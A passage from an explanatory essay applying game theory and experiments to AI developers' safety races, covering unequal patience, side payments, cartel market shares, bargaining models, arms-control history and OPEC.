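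A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose all their earnings. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Even with the 90 percent maximum, taking a little risk could greatly increase a player's expected earnings. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, that player would win the whole prize and have expected earnings of 99 units.

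The main analysis covers 338 participants. The results supported neither preregistered prediction. Participants were just as likely to choose unsafe development with a 60 percent maximum as with 90 percent, and their risk attitudes, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent treatment later. Behaviour differed in that treatment, but the paper's figure caption and regression results give opposite directions for the difference.

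The clearest pattern came from a later, exploratory analysis. After a participant played safe, their odds of playing unsafe in the next round were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had played unsafe. The evidence on race position is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both had played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step a participant was ahead. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each participant's first move. After rounds in which participants had played unsafe, the estimates instead show those further ahead as slightly more likely to do so again.

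In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first five rounds, the models' rates of unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Each model's behaviour mostly stayed within a narrow range, while people varied widely.

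The effect of race position depended on the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed: it chose unsafe development 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from selection, since a player that often chooses unsafe development is more likely to lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

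It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

Neither experiment tests unequal patience. The 80 percent chance of continuing works much like a discount factor of 0.8 per round, but it was the same for both players in every race. Neither team measured patience, and the human sessions lasted about 20 minutes, too short for anyone's ordinary discount rate to matter. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiments cannot show who would invest in safety that protects both sides.

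In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024) gave participants different discount factors in repeated coordination games, in which both players do better if they settle on the same plan. Even small differences in patience significantly reduced failures to coordinate, because players had an obvious plan in which the less patient player got the higher payoffs first.

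## Keeping an agreement when one side is less patient

In that experiment, a player who had agreed to a plan gained nothing by abandoning it. Developers who agree to slow down may gain a lot by breaking the agreement, and an impatient one is more tempted because it cares less about later retaliation. If both sides get the same terms, whether the agreement lasts depends on the less patient one. But a patient side can pay an impatient one to comply, and then the average of their discount factors matters instead of the lower one.

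### The critical discount factor

Suppose two developers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, both get R if they both pace and P if they both race. If only one races, it gets T and its rival gets S. Both follow a grim trigger, so after a single breach they both race in every later round.

A developer with discount factor δ_i can expect R/(1 − δ_i) if it keeps pacing. If it races now, it gets T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δ_i P/(1 − δ_i). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if

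δ_i ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The right side is the critical discount factor. It rises with the gain from cheating, T − R, and falls as a joint race becomes more painful. *Equilibrium Restoration in a Class of Tolerant Strategies* (Balanquit, 2011) uses the same threshold to define an impatient player as one that would cheat even if the punishment lasted forever.

The rival's patience does not appear in the formula, so each developer has to pass the test alone. Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. This is the first game in the opening section, except that a joint race now pays 1 instead of 2, which lowers the critical discount factor from 0.67 to 0.5. If the developers have discount factors of 0.8 and 0.4, their options are worth the following:

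| Discount factor | Keep pacing | Race now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 |

The impatient developer cheats, and the agreement fails.

A discount factor of 0.4 corresponds to a discount rate of 92 percent a year if a rival takes one year to respond to a breach, but only 23 percent a year if the rival takes four. Even moderate impatience can therefore break an agreement when responses are slow.

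### Paying the less patient side

Developer i will keep the agreement only if its payoff is at least (1 − δ_i)T + δ_i P in every round. This minimum is 1.8 for the patient developer and 3.4 for the impatient one, for a total of 5.2. Joint pacing gives them 6, which is enough for both, but an equal split gives the impatient developer only 3, which is 0.4 too little.

The patient developer can make up the difference with a side payment of 0.4 a round, made after it sees the other side comply. It then keeps 2.6 a round, well above the 1.8 it needs. It also has good reason to make the payment, since withholding 0.4 would start a race that lowers its payoff by 1.6 in every later round, a loss worth 6.4 today. A payment of exactly 0.4 makes the impatient developer indifferent, and any payment from 0.4 to 1.2 would leave both willing to continue.

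If the patient developer paid at the start of each round, its rival could take the money and then race. Only the loss of later payments would deter the rival, and at a discount factor of 0.4 each payment would have to be 1.

Adding the two developers' minimum payoffs gives the general rule. Joint pacing with side payments is possible if 2R is at least the sum of the two minimums, which simplifies to

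(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Whether the agreement can hold now depends on the average discount factor instead of the lowest. In the example the average is 0.6, above the required 0.5. If the average is too low, varying the payments over time does not help. Each round then yields less than the two developers need, so they would have to cover the shortfall with promises about later rounds, and those promises would grow without limit.

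The plain average works only if both sides have the same amount at stake. If every payoff of the impatient developer were three times as large, it would need 1.2 a round to comply, which is the most the patient developer could pay. A small, patient developer may therefore be unable to pay a much larger, impatient rival enough to keep it in an agreement.

The necessary payment can also be very small. In the two-rate version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where the impatient firm barely preferred racing, a continuing payment of about half a percent of its profits would keep it pacing. These calculations for AI developers are not published results, but economists have studied the general case of side payments between players with unequal patience.

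*The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Fong and Surti, 2009) finds that in the best agreements for the players, the repeated payments run from the impatient player to the patient one. This makes sense if the payments are like repayments on a loan, though it seems to contradict the example above. Suppose the impatient developer has a discount factor of 0.6, so it would pace without being paid. It can give up 0.4 a round and still comply. Paying 0.4 every round from the second round on costs it 0.6 in today's terms and is worth 1.6 to the patient developer. If the patient developer pays 1 in the first round in return, both gain.

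Fong and Surti find that when the difference in patience is large enough, the best agreements involve only partial cooperation, even if full cooperation would maximise the total payoff in each round. For example, with discount factors of 0.7 and 0.28, no payment can sustain joint pacing, but the impatient developer could race in every round and pay its rival between 1 and 1.12 a round to pace. Both developers would do better than in a joint race. The public might not benefit, because if the danger depends on the most advanced system, as in the pacing model, slowing only one developer does not reduce it.

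### Market shares as side payments

A cartel can compensate an impatient member without paying it, by letting it serve more of the market. The study of unequal patience in cartels goes back to *Collusion among asymmetric firms* (Harrington, 1989), in which two firms with different discount factors agree on a price and on how to divide the customers. According to *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson, 2006), Harrington's firms split the market equally if both discount factors are above 0.5, but this result depends on how they bargain.

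Andersson derives the share that each firm needs. Both sell the same product, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. At the agreed price the market yields a profit of π per period, of which firm i gets a share s_i. If it undercuts the price slightly, it takes the whole π once, and the price war that follows leaves both firms with nothing. It therefore keeps the agreement if s_i π/(1 − δ_i) is at least π, or

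s_i ≥ 1 − δ_i

A firm with a discount factor of 0.8 needs 20 percent of the market to keep to the agreement, and one with 0.4 needs 60 percent. Since the shares must add up to 1, two firms can collude only if their discount factors add up to at least 1. With n firms, the average discount factor must be at least (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.83 for six.

Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, prove that this average determines whether the firms can collude, even if they can change their shares and prices over time. If it is strictly below the threshold, the firms compete in every period of every equilibrium. If it is above, they can sustain even the monopoly price. Differences in patience do not in themselves prevent collusion, because the patient firms are willing to give up customers to keep the impatient ones in the agreement.

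Obara and Zincenko also consider firms with limited capacity. For these firms, sustaining a price closer to the monopoly level requires a higher average discount factor, so a cartel that cannot hold the monopoly price may still hold a lower one. Similarly, developers who could not sustain a strict slowdown might sustain a milder one, if it left less to gain by cheating.

Over time, the most patient and the most impatient firms tend to dominate the market. Judging by the shares above, this is probably because the most impatient firm needs the largest share to stay in the cartel, while the most patient firm is the most willing to wait for whatever is left.

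A side payment can also make an agreement harder to keep. Hattori (2021), in *Profit-Sharing vs Price-Fixing Collusion with Heterogeneous Firms*, compares collusion with and without side payments when two firms differ in both costs and patience. If the firms are equally patient, collusion with payments is more sustainable. But if the low-cost firm is also more patient, collusion without payments may be the only sustainable kind. The firms bargain over the terms, and the resulting payment need not be the one that would best sustain the agreement.

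### Paying the impatient side early

Rivals with unequal patience can also trade across time. A payoff ten rounds away keeps 35 percent of its value for a player with a discount factor of 0.9 and 90 percent for one with 0.99. Both can gain if the impatient player gets the better payoffs early and the patient one gets them later. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that such trades let players reach combinations of payoffs that equally patient players could not. It also shows that many of these plans cannot be sustained, however patient the players are.

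Two plans for the game above show the difference. In both, the impatient side races alone for the first ten rounds while the patient side paces, and the plans differ only from round 11 on. Each average in the table is the constant payoff per round that a side would value as highly as the plan.

| From round 11 on | Impatient side's average (δ = 0.9) | Patient side's average (δ = 0.99) | Sustainable? |
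|---|---|---|---|
| The patient side races alone in every round | 3.26 | 4.52 | No |
| Joint pacing alternates with the patient side racing alone | 3.81 | 3.61 | Yes |

At the start, both sides prefer either plan to permanent joint pacing, which would give them 3 each. But under the plan in the top row, the impatient side gets nothing from round 11 on. It could then get at least 1 a round by racing, so it has no reason to keep to the plan. A patient side that foresees this will not make the early sacrifice. The other plan still gives the impatient side 3 in every second round, which is enough to keep it in the agreement.

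Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, work out which average payoffs can be sustained in a different prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation gives both players 5, mutual defection gives them 4 and 2 respectively, and the most they can get in a single round is 9 and 7. If the players are equally patient and player 1 averages 8, player 2 can average at most 1.25, less than the 2 it could secure by defecting. If player 2 is much more patient, averages of 8 and 5 become sustainable. Averages of 8.9 and 6.9 are technically possible but never sustainable, because nearly all of the patient player's payoff comes late, when the impatient player must still get at least 4 a round. That limits the patient player to 5.4.

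Trading across time can get cooperation even from a player who would break an ordinary agreement. Balanquit has the patient player tolerate a breach at regular intervals. In the running example, suppose the impatient side, with a discount factor of 0.4, may race in every odd round but must pace in the even ones. In an even round, it gets 5.95 from complying and 5.67 from cheating, because complying lets it race again in the next round. The patient side needs a discount factor of at least 0.84 to accept this. In Balanquit's own example, the temptation to cheat is slightly smaller (4 instead of 5), and the plan works for impatient players with discount factors from 0.26 up to the critical level of 0.33 and patient players with discount factors above 0.77.

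Tolerating breaches only at the start does not work, because past tolerance does not change what the impatient side stands to gain or lose from then on. If that side races alone for ten rounds and both are then supposed to pace forever, complying in round 11 is worth 5 to it and cheating is still worth 5.67. Balanquit proves that early tolerance of any length fails if the impatient player's discount factor is below its critical value.

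Cartels can make the same kind of trade gradually. *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024) derives a path in which the less patient firms start with the largest market share and slowly cede it to the more patient ones. For AI developers, trading money or customers this way would be much safer than trading turns at racing, since a single round of unrestrained development could cause a disaster.

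### How people trade across time

Agranov and colleagues tested experimentally whether people discover such trades. In each round, two players chose between two plans. If they chose the same plan, one player got 6 points and the other got 1, and the plan determined who got the 6. Otherwise, both got nothing. Before each game, the players could discuss strategy in a chat window.

Agranov and colleagues gave players different discount factors by varying the chance that later rounds would still count towards their earnings. After every round, this chance was 30 percent for an impatient player and 90 percent for a patient one. Players made their choices in blocks of twelve rounds and learned only afterwards when their earnings had stopped. The 204 participants each played ten games in one of four treatments, and the results below come from the last five games.

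| Chances of continuing | Took turns | Traded across time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 53% | 19% |
| 90% and 90% | 91% | 0% |
| 40% and 30% | 39% | 22% |
| 90% and 30% | 1% | 93% |

In the most unequal treatment, the impatient player usually got 6 points a round for the first two or three rounds, and the patient player got 6 in all later rounds. The impatient player's start lasted three rounds in 70 percent of these trades, although two would have maximised the players' combined payoffs. A three-round start still gave both players much higher expected payoffs than taking turns, with 8.4 points instead of 6.9 for the impatient player and 46 instead of 34 for the patient one.

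In this treatment, no pair that agreed on such a trade broke it, but the game gave them no reason to. When the patient player's turn came, the impatient one got 1 point by going along and nothing by resisting. In a prisoner's dilemma, resisting would have earned more. Round 4 also had only a 2.7 percent chance of counting for the impatient players. So the experiment shows that people readily find a trade across time when they know each other's patience and can talk, but it does not test whether an impatient side would later keep a promise it could gain by breaking.

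### What one AI developer could pay another

An AI developer could offer a rival money, customers, computing power or technology. Market share suits a cartel because members receive it continuously and lose it when the agreement ends, but competition law would normally forbid AI companies from dividing up their customers. Computing power rented out cheaply month by month would also be easy to cut off. However, the rival could use either computing power or money to race.

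Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose giving the lagging state technology in return for restraint. Their model has two equally patient states, one ahead of the other. Research brings discoveries at random, and each discovery has the same chance of turning out to be transformative AI, which gives its owner a lasting benefit and its rival a lasting loss. Research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. In the cooperative equilibrium, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either breaks the agreement, they race from then on.

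Under an agreement, the leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gains a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting. Whether they can agree depends on the size of the lead. In one numerical example, they can agree when the lead is two discoveries. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to share anything. Higher stakes can make agreement possible at larger leads, because a leader with more to lose will share technology with a rival that is further behind.

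Cash can sometimes sustain the agreement in this model too, but it can fail where sharing technology succeeds. If the laggard stops its research and receives only money, it falls further behind every year. Eventually the leader has nothing to fear from the laggard and stops paying. The laggard foresees this and starts to race before it is too late, so the leader has no reason to pay in the first place. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, and *The IAEA Solution* stresses that this preserves the laggard's threat to resume racing.

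Stafford and Trager compare this bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and the final text also promised those countries help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. How much the treaty contributed to this is uncertain, since military alliances also discouraged proliferation, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons.

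The two states in Stafford and Trager's model are equally patient, but an example shows how unequal patience could help them. Suppose a leader offers a laggard computing power for ten years, as long as the laggard stays out of the race. The computing power costs the leader 10 a year to provide and is worth 10 a year to the laggard. If the laggard races instead, it has a 20 percent chance of taking from the leader a prize worth 100 a year forever, starting in ten years.

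| Discount rate | Ten years of computing power | A 20 percent chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79 | 243 |
| 20% | 43 | 14 |

The leader offers the computing power if protecting its prize is worth more to it, so only a patient leader makes the offer. The laggard accepts if the computing power is worth more to it than the chance of the prize, so only an impatient laggard accepts. Of the four possible pairings, only a patient leader and an impatient laggard reach an agreement, which is a trade across time of the kind that Lehrer and Pauzner describe. If the impatient side is ahead, the leader makes no offer and the laggard would refuse one.

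### Near and distant finishing lines

The laggard in this example will not stay satisfied. As the ten years pass, fewer payments remain and the prize gets closer. When the prize is about five and a half years away, a laggard with a 20 percent discount rate would rather race, provided it still has the same chance of winning. The leader could have foreseen this, so it would not have begun paying. An impatient rival is therefore easy to satisfy only while the finishing line is distant. Stafford and Trager avoid this problem by assuming that nobody knows where the finishing line is and that the chance of reaching it with the next discovery never changes.

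An early evolutionary model also found that a distant finishing line favours caution. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers need W steps to win a final prize B, and they compete for a smaller benefit b at each step. Developers who skip precautions move faster and avoid their cost, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and some play safe at first and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better rather than plan ahead, so the model needs no discount rate.

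The outcome depends on whether the prize per step, B/W, is larger or smaller than b. With B = 10,000 and b = 4, the prize in a race of 100 steps is 100 per step, and unsafe developers take over unless the risk of a setback is very high. In a race of a million steps, the prize is only 0.01 per step, and the safe and copying developers do better if the risk of a setback, or the chance of being caught, is high enough.

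Han and colleagues find that, in a short race, unsafe behaviour harms the group if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one. But safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 50 percent faster, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between those thresholds, all developers would be better off if they behaved safely, but unsafe behaviour prevails. Below 33 percent, the group does better in the model by taking the risk, although the model counts only the developers' own payoffs.

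Among forward-looking developers, a less patient one values a distant prize much less. A prize of 10,000 that is 100 rounds away is worth 3,660 today at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.27 at 0.9. The patient developer may already be racing for the prize while the impatient one still cares mainly about the benefits of the next few rounds. With 20 rounds to go, the prize is worth more than 1,200 even to the impatient developer. If both sides expect a breakthrough within a few years, an agreement that relies on one side's lack of interest in the distant future is unlikely to survive.

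### When winning ends the game

In Stafford and Trager's model, neither state can make another move once one of them has transformative AI. If a real lead in AI could become permanent in the same way, a developer that broke an agreement and gained that lead might escape punishment.

The critical discount factor can be adjusted for this. Suppose that a developer who cheats has a chance w of gaining permanent dominance, worth D in every later round. Otherwise its rival retaliates and it gets P as before. The expected payoff after cheating is then wD + (1 − w)P, which replaces P in the formula:

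δ_i ≥ (T − R)/(T − wD − (1 − w)P)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and D = 5, even a modest chance of dominance makes a large difference:

| Chance that cheating brings permanent dominance | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% | None below 1 |

The side payment that saved the agreement between developers with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.4 stops working once the chance of dominance is above one in six, because their average discount factor of 0.6 is then too low. At a 25 percent chance of dominance, the impatient developer would need 0.8 a round to comply, but the patient one would also prefer to cheat if it had to pay more than 0.4.

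A third developer can also lower the two rivals' effective discount factors. Suppose that in every round it has a 20 percent chance of winning permanently and leaving the rivals with nothing, whatever they do. Their effective discount factors then fall to 0.64 and 0.32. The average is 0.48, so no side payment can sustain the agreement, even if cheating brings no chance of dominance.

If the impatient side is promised a share of the prize for keeping the agreement, it needs some way to enforce that share after the race, because a permanent winner would have no reason to keep the promise. One way is to own part of the winner's company under a legal system that the winner cannot ignore. A payment before the race ends avoids this problem, but the impatient side could then take it and carry on racing.

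If dominance is valuable enough, the patient side becomes harder to keep in the agreement than the impatient one. Suppose dominance is worth 20 a round instead of 5 and cheating secures it a quarter of the time. The impatient developer would then need 5.3 a round to comply and the patient one 5.6, while joint pacing still gives each only 3. As in McBride and Skaperdas' model of conflict, caring more about the future makes a decisive victory more attractive.

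## Bargaining over the terms of an agreement

Two developers may both prefer a slowdown to a race and be willing to keep to one, yet fail to agree on what each should give up. Many cartels break down over the same problem. Andersson quotes a survey by Levenstein and Suslow (2002), which found that bargaining problems ended about a quarter of cartel episodes and were a much more common threat than secret cheating.

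Patience affects the terms in two opposite ways. The more patient side is more willing to wait for a better offer, so it gets the larger share if both sides are sure to comply. If only self-interest holds the agreement together, the impatient side may get more, because it would cheat if it got less. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how long a cheater can go unpunished.

### Taking turns to make offers

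The standard model of bargaining over time comes from Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players divide a surplus of 1. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 either accepts it or makes a counteroffer one round later. They alternate offers until one of them accepts. Neither gets anything before then, and each round of delay multiplies player i's payoff by its discount factor, δ_i.

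Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that player 2 keeps when it proposes. By rejecting an offer, player 2 can get y a round later, which is worth δ₂y now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly that much and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

This division is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the players agree to it in the first round. With equal discount factors, the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), as *Information Bargaining* (2025) notes in restating the theorem. This is slightly more than half because the other player would have to wait to make its own offer.

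Unequal patience makes a much larger difference. If offers are a year apart, a player with a discount rate of 5 percent facing a rival with a rate of 20 percent gets 82 percent of the surplus when it proposes first and 78 percent when it proposes second. As offers become more frequent, the advantage of going first disappears and the more patient player's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), or 80 percent here, where r₁ is its own rate and r₂ is its rival's. In this limit, only the ratio of the two rates matters, so players with rates of 1 and 4 percent would divide the surplus the same way. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022), which models bargainers who can build a reputation for stubbornness, also derives bargaining power from this ratio.

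People respond to patience much less than the formula predicts. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) had pairs of participants bargain over money in a single session. Each rejected offer delayed one participant's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and carried a 25 percent risk of ending the game without a deal. The participants facing shorter delays got better terms, but the average effect was below 3.5 percent of the money at stake. About half of all opening offers were equal splits.

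The advantage also depended on the possibility of immediate payment, and was no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues delayed everyone's payment by an extra week. This is a reason for caution in applying the finding to agreements between AI developers, since much of the benefit of a slowdown would come later no matter when they signed.

### Holding out for a better deal

In Rubinstein's model, players reach a deal immediately and never break it, but governments often take time to reach deals and later break them. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Fearon combined both problems in one model, in which two states first bargain over a deal and then decide whether to comply with it.

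Only two deals are possible in the bargaining phase. State 1 would get x a year under the deal it prefers and y under the other, while state 2 would get 1 − x or 1 − y. Each state holds out, hoping the other will give in. Until they agree, state 1 loses c₁ a year and state 2 loses c₂. Game theorists call such a contest a war of attrition.

In the enforcement phase, the states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under a grim trigger. A state that cheats gets a per year until its rival can respond, which takes a time Δ, and after that both bear the costs of non-cooperation forever. A state that gets z a year from the deal will comply if

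e^(−rΔ) ≥ (a − z)/(a + c)

The left side is the state's discount factor over the detection lag, and the right side is the critical discount factor from the previous section. As before, patience and quick detection make a deal easier to keep. The state with worse terms is more tempted to cheat.

Patience has the opposite effect on the bargaining phase. A patient state gives more weight to the years in which it would enjoy better terms, and it loses less by postponing a deal. Both states therefore hold out longer. In the equilibria with the most delay, the average time to agreement is

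(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, x = 1, y = 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10 percent, which gives an average delay of one year. The delay would be two years at a rate of 5 percent and six months at 20 percent. Other equilibria have less delay, including some in which one state gives in at once.

Fearon also considers states that know only their own costs, which lie between 1 and 2. A state with cost c holds out for (1/r) ln(c/(2(c − 1))) years, so states with lower costs wait longer. The states agree as soon as one gives in, so this formula implies an average delay of (1 − ln 2)/r, or about three years at a 10 percent discount rate. Fearon instead gives the average delay as (ln 8 − 1)/r, or about eleven years, but that is the average of the longer of the two planned waits. With either figure, halving the discount rate doubles the delay.

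These results depend on few deals being possible. If the states know each other's preferences and can propose any compromise, most models predict immediate agreement at every discount rate, as Rubinstein's does. If the states have private information, long standoffs are possible but not inevitable.

### The example of nuclear arms control

Fearon applies the model to arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1950s neither side could check the other's compliance without on-site inspections, which the Soviet leadership refused because it expected inspectors to spy. The model predicts that states will not bargain seriously over a deal that nobody could enforce. Consistent with this, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used the talks largely to win over public opinion.

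Dulles also had a reason to wait. In a memo of June 1955, he argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. Fearon reads the memo as evidence of a war of attrition, in which Dulles knew the race was expensive but expected the Soviet side to give in first. Other scholars have concluded that American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could get.

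The United States and the Soviet Union began serious bargaining over nuclear arms once they could monitor each other. Each could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the treaty of 1963 banned, and by the time of the talks that led to the SALT I agreements of 1972, each could count the other's missiles with reconnaissance satellites. In those talks, the terms replaced cheating as the main obstacle, especially the questions of which missiles would count and how many each side could keep.

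This history fits the model but does not isolate the effect of patience. Better monitoring coincided with other political changes, and Fearon had no direct measure of any leader's discount rate. As a rough substitute, he compares agreements by how long the parties expect them to last. Border disputes and civil wars, whose settlements are supposed to be permanent, often last for years, while central banks quickly agree on a joint intervention in currency markets, though these cases also differ in many other ways.

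### A standoff between unequally patient sides

Fearon gives both states the same discount rate. Extending the model to two rates, which the paper does not do, can surprisingly make the patient side more likely to concede first. In the equilibria with delay, each side must concede just often enough to keep the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. How often the patient side concedes therefore depends on the impatient side's discount rate, and vice versa. With costs of 5 and discount rates of 5 and 20 percent, the patient side concedes at a rate of 1 a year and the impatient side at 0.25, so the patient side concedes first four times out of five.

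This prediction is hard to believe, and a small change to the assumptions reverses it. The economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul studied bargaining in which each side might be a stubborn type that never gives in. If each side has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, every month that the patient side holds out is strong evidence that it is, since it would otherwise probably have conceded. The impatient side's refusals are weaker evidence. With the same numbers as before, Abreu and Gul's method gives a 97 percent probability that the impatient side gives in immediately.

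The more patient side then has the advantage again, as in Rubinstein's model. Unequal discount rates also shorten the talks. If both sides had a discount rate of 5 percent, neither would have a reason to give in at once, and the standoff would last about two years on average. Two patient rivals may therefore find it harder to agree on terms than a patient and an impatient one, even though they would find the agreement easier to keep.

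### When impatience brings better terms

In *Rewarding Impatience* (2004), the political scientist Lisa Blaydes used a simplified version of Fearon's model to argue that impatience can strengthen a state's bargaining position. As in Fearon's article, a prisoner's dilemma follows the bargaining. The patient state offers its partner good terms to keep it from cheating, as patient cartel members do when they give up customers. The argument applies only when the impatient state discounts the future more heavily than some threshold, because below that it would comply with ordinary terms anyway.

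Blaydes tested the idea on the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose members agree to limit how much oil they pump. A government that urgently needs revenue, or that may soon fall, has reason to discount the future heavily. Blaydes compared members by wealth, population and political stability, and found that OPEC let the poor, populous and unstable ones overproduce. Blaydes concludes that these countries are above the threshold at which impatience brings better terms.

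Goodrich (2006), in *A Comment on ‘Rewarding Impatience’*, reported computer-related errors in Blaydes's statistical analysis and re-estimated the models without them. Goodrich then added more control variables and country fixed effects, which remove any lasting difference between countries and leave only changes within each one. This is a demanding test of Blaydes's idea, because a country that is poor and populous one year is usually still so the next.

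Blaydes (2006) pointed out in a reply, *‘Rewarding Impatience’ Revisited*, that the criticism concerned only the statistical section at the end of the article. The theoretical argument therefore still stands, but the original estimates are not reliable evidence for it.

Even a flawless analysis would not show why those countries pumped more. OPEC may have conceded larger quotas to keep them in the cartel, or they may have ignored their quotas because they needed the money. The second explanation involves impatience but no bargaining. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Colgan ran four tests and found that OPEC has little or no effect on how much its members produce, which supports this explanation. If he is right, there was hardly any agreement in which impatience could have won these countries better terms.

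Oil producers and AI developers also differ in how tempted they are to cheat on an agreement. A barrel sold today cannot be sold later, and Griffin and Xiong conclude in *The Incentive to Cheat* that this substantially weakens the temptation for OPEC members to exceed their quotas. A developer that secretly trains a stronger model does not deplete a comparable resource, and the work may make its next model easier to build.

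### Where one effect gives way to the other

Andersson's cartel model contains both effects, so it can show where one begins to outweigh the other. The two firms bargain by Rubinstein's rules over how to share the market, but can propose only divisions that both would keep to. As the previous section explained, firm i needs a share of at least 1 − δ_i to comply. The table applies Andersson's formulas to a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 that makes the first offer to a rival.

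| Rival's discount factor | Share the rival would get by Rubinstein's formula | Share it needs to comply | Share it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 10% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 20% | 29% |
| 0.76 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 80% | 80% |

As the rival becomes less patient, its share first falls, as Rubinstein predicts, because it is more eager to settle. Once its discount factor drops below about 0.76, its share rises, as Blaydes predicts, because a smaller share would no longer keep it in the cartel.

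*Bargaining and Communication in Games* (Andersson, 2008) finds that the most patient firm always earns the highest profit, measured by what each firm's future income is worth to it, even when a less patient firm has a larger market share. In the bottom row, the impatient rival has 80 percent of the customers but values its income at only one period's profit from the whole market, while the patient firm values the income from its 20 percent at two periods' profit.

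Andersson uses the same discount factor for the wait between offers and the time a cheater has before its rival responds. In practice these periods can be very different, since negotiators may exchange offers every week while a violation stays hidden for a year. Treating them separately, which Andersson does not do, shows how much compliance depends on detection. Suppose offers are frequent and the firms have discount rates of 5 and 20 percent. By Rubinstein's formula, the less patient firm gets 20 percent of the market. To comply, it needs a share of at least 1 − e^(−0.2Δ), where Δ is the detection lag in years.

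| Time before a cheater faces a response | Share the impatient firm needs to comply | Share it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 20% |
| 6 months | 10% | 20% |
| 1 year | 18% | 20% |
| 2 years | 33% | 33% |
| 4 years | 55% | 55% |

The effect of impatience on the terms reverses when detection takes a little over thirteen months. If detection is faster, the impatient firm accepts poor terms because it wants a deal soon, but if it is slower, the firm gets better terms because its promise is less credible. This threshold would differ for AI developers because they continue to earn money when an agreement fails, whereas both firms earn nothing in the price war in Andersson's model.

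### Negotiating a pause while development continues

In most bargaining models, what the players are dividing stays the same while they negotiate. Bargaining over a pause in AI development would be different, because without an interim freeze each side would keep building stronger systems during the talks.

The danger of a disaster makes delay worse for both sides. If a disaster would leave both with nothing and an agreement would remove the risk, the hazard rate during the talks adds to each side's discount rate. This tends to make the terms more equal. With discount rates of 5 and 20 percent, the patient side's share of the gains under Rubinstein's formula is 80 percent with no danger, 67 percent if the hazard is 10 percent a year, and 56 percent if it is 50 percent a year.

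If the two sides disagree about the danger, though, the more worried one is at a disadvantage. Suppose the patient side believes that each year of talks carries a 30 percent risk of disaster, its rival believes there is no risk, and each knows what the other thinks. The patient side then bargains as if its discount rate were 35 percent, and its share falls to 36 percent. A developer that takes both the long term and the risk seriously would be well suited to keeping a pause but could be in a weak position when negotiating one.

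A developer whose lead is growing loses less from another month without a deal, and it may expect better terms later. Dulles reasoned this way about the Soviet economy. Patience strengthens the developer's bargaining position, but even an impatient developer could hold out if it were gaining quickly.

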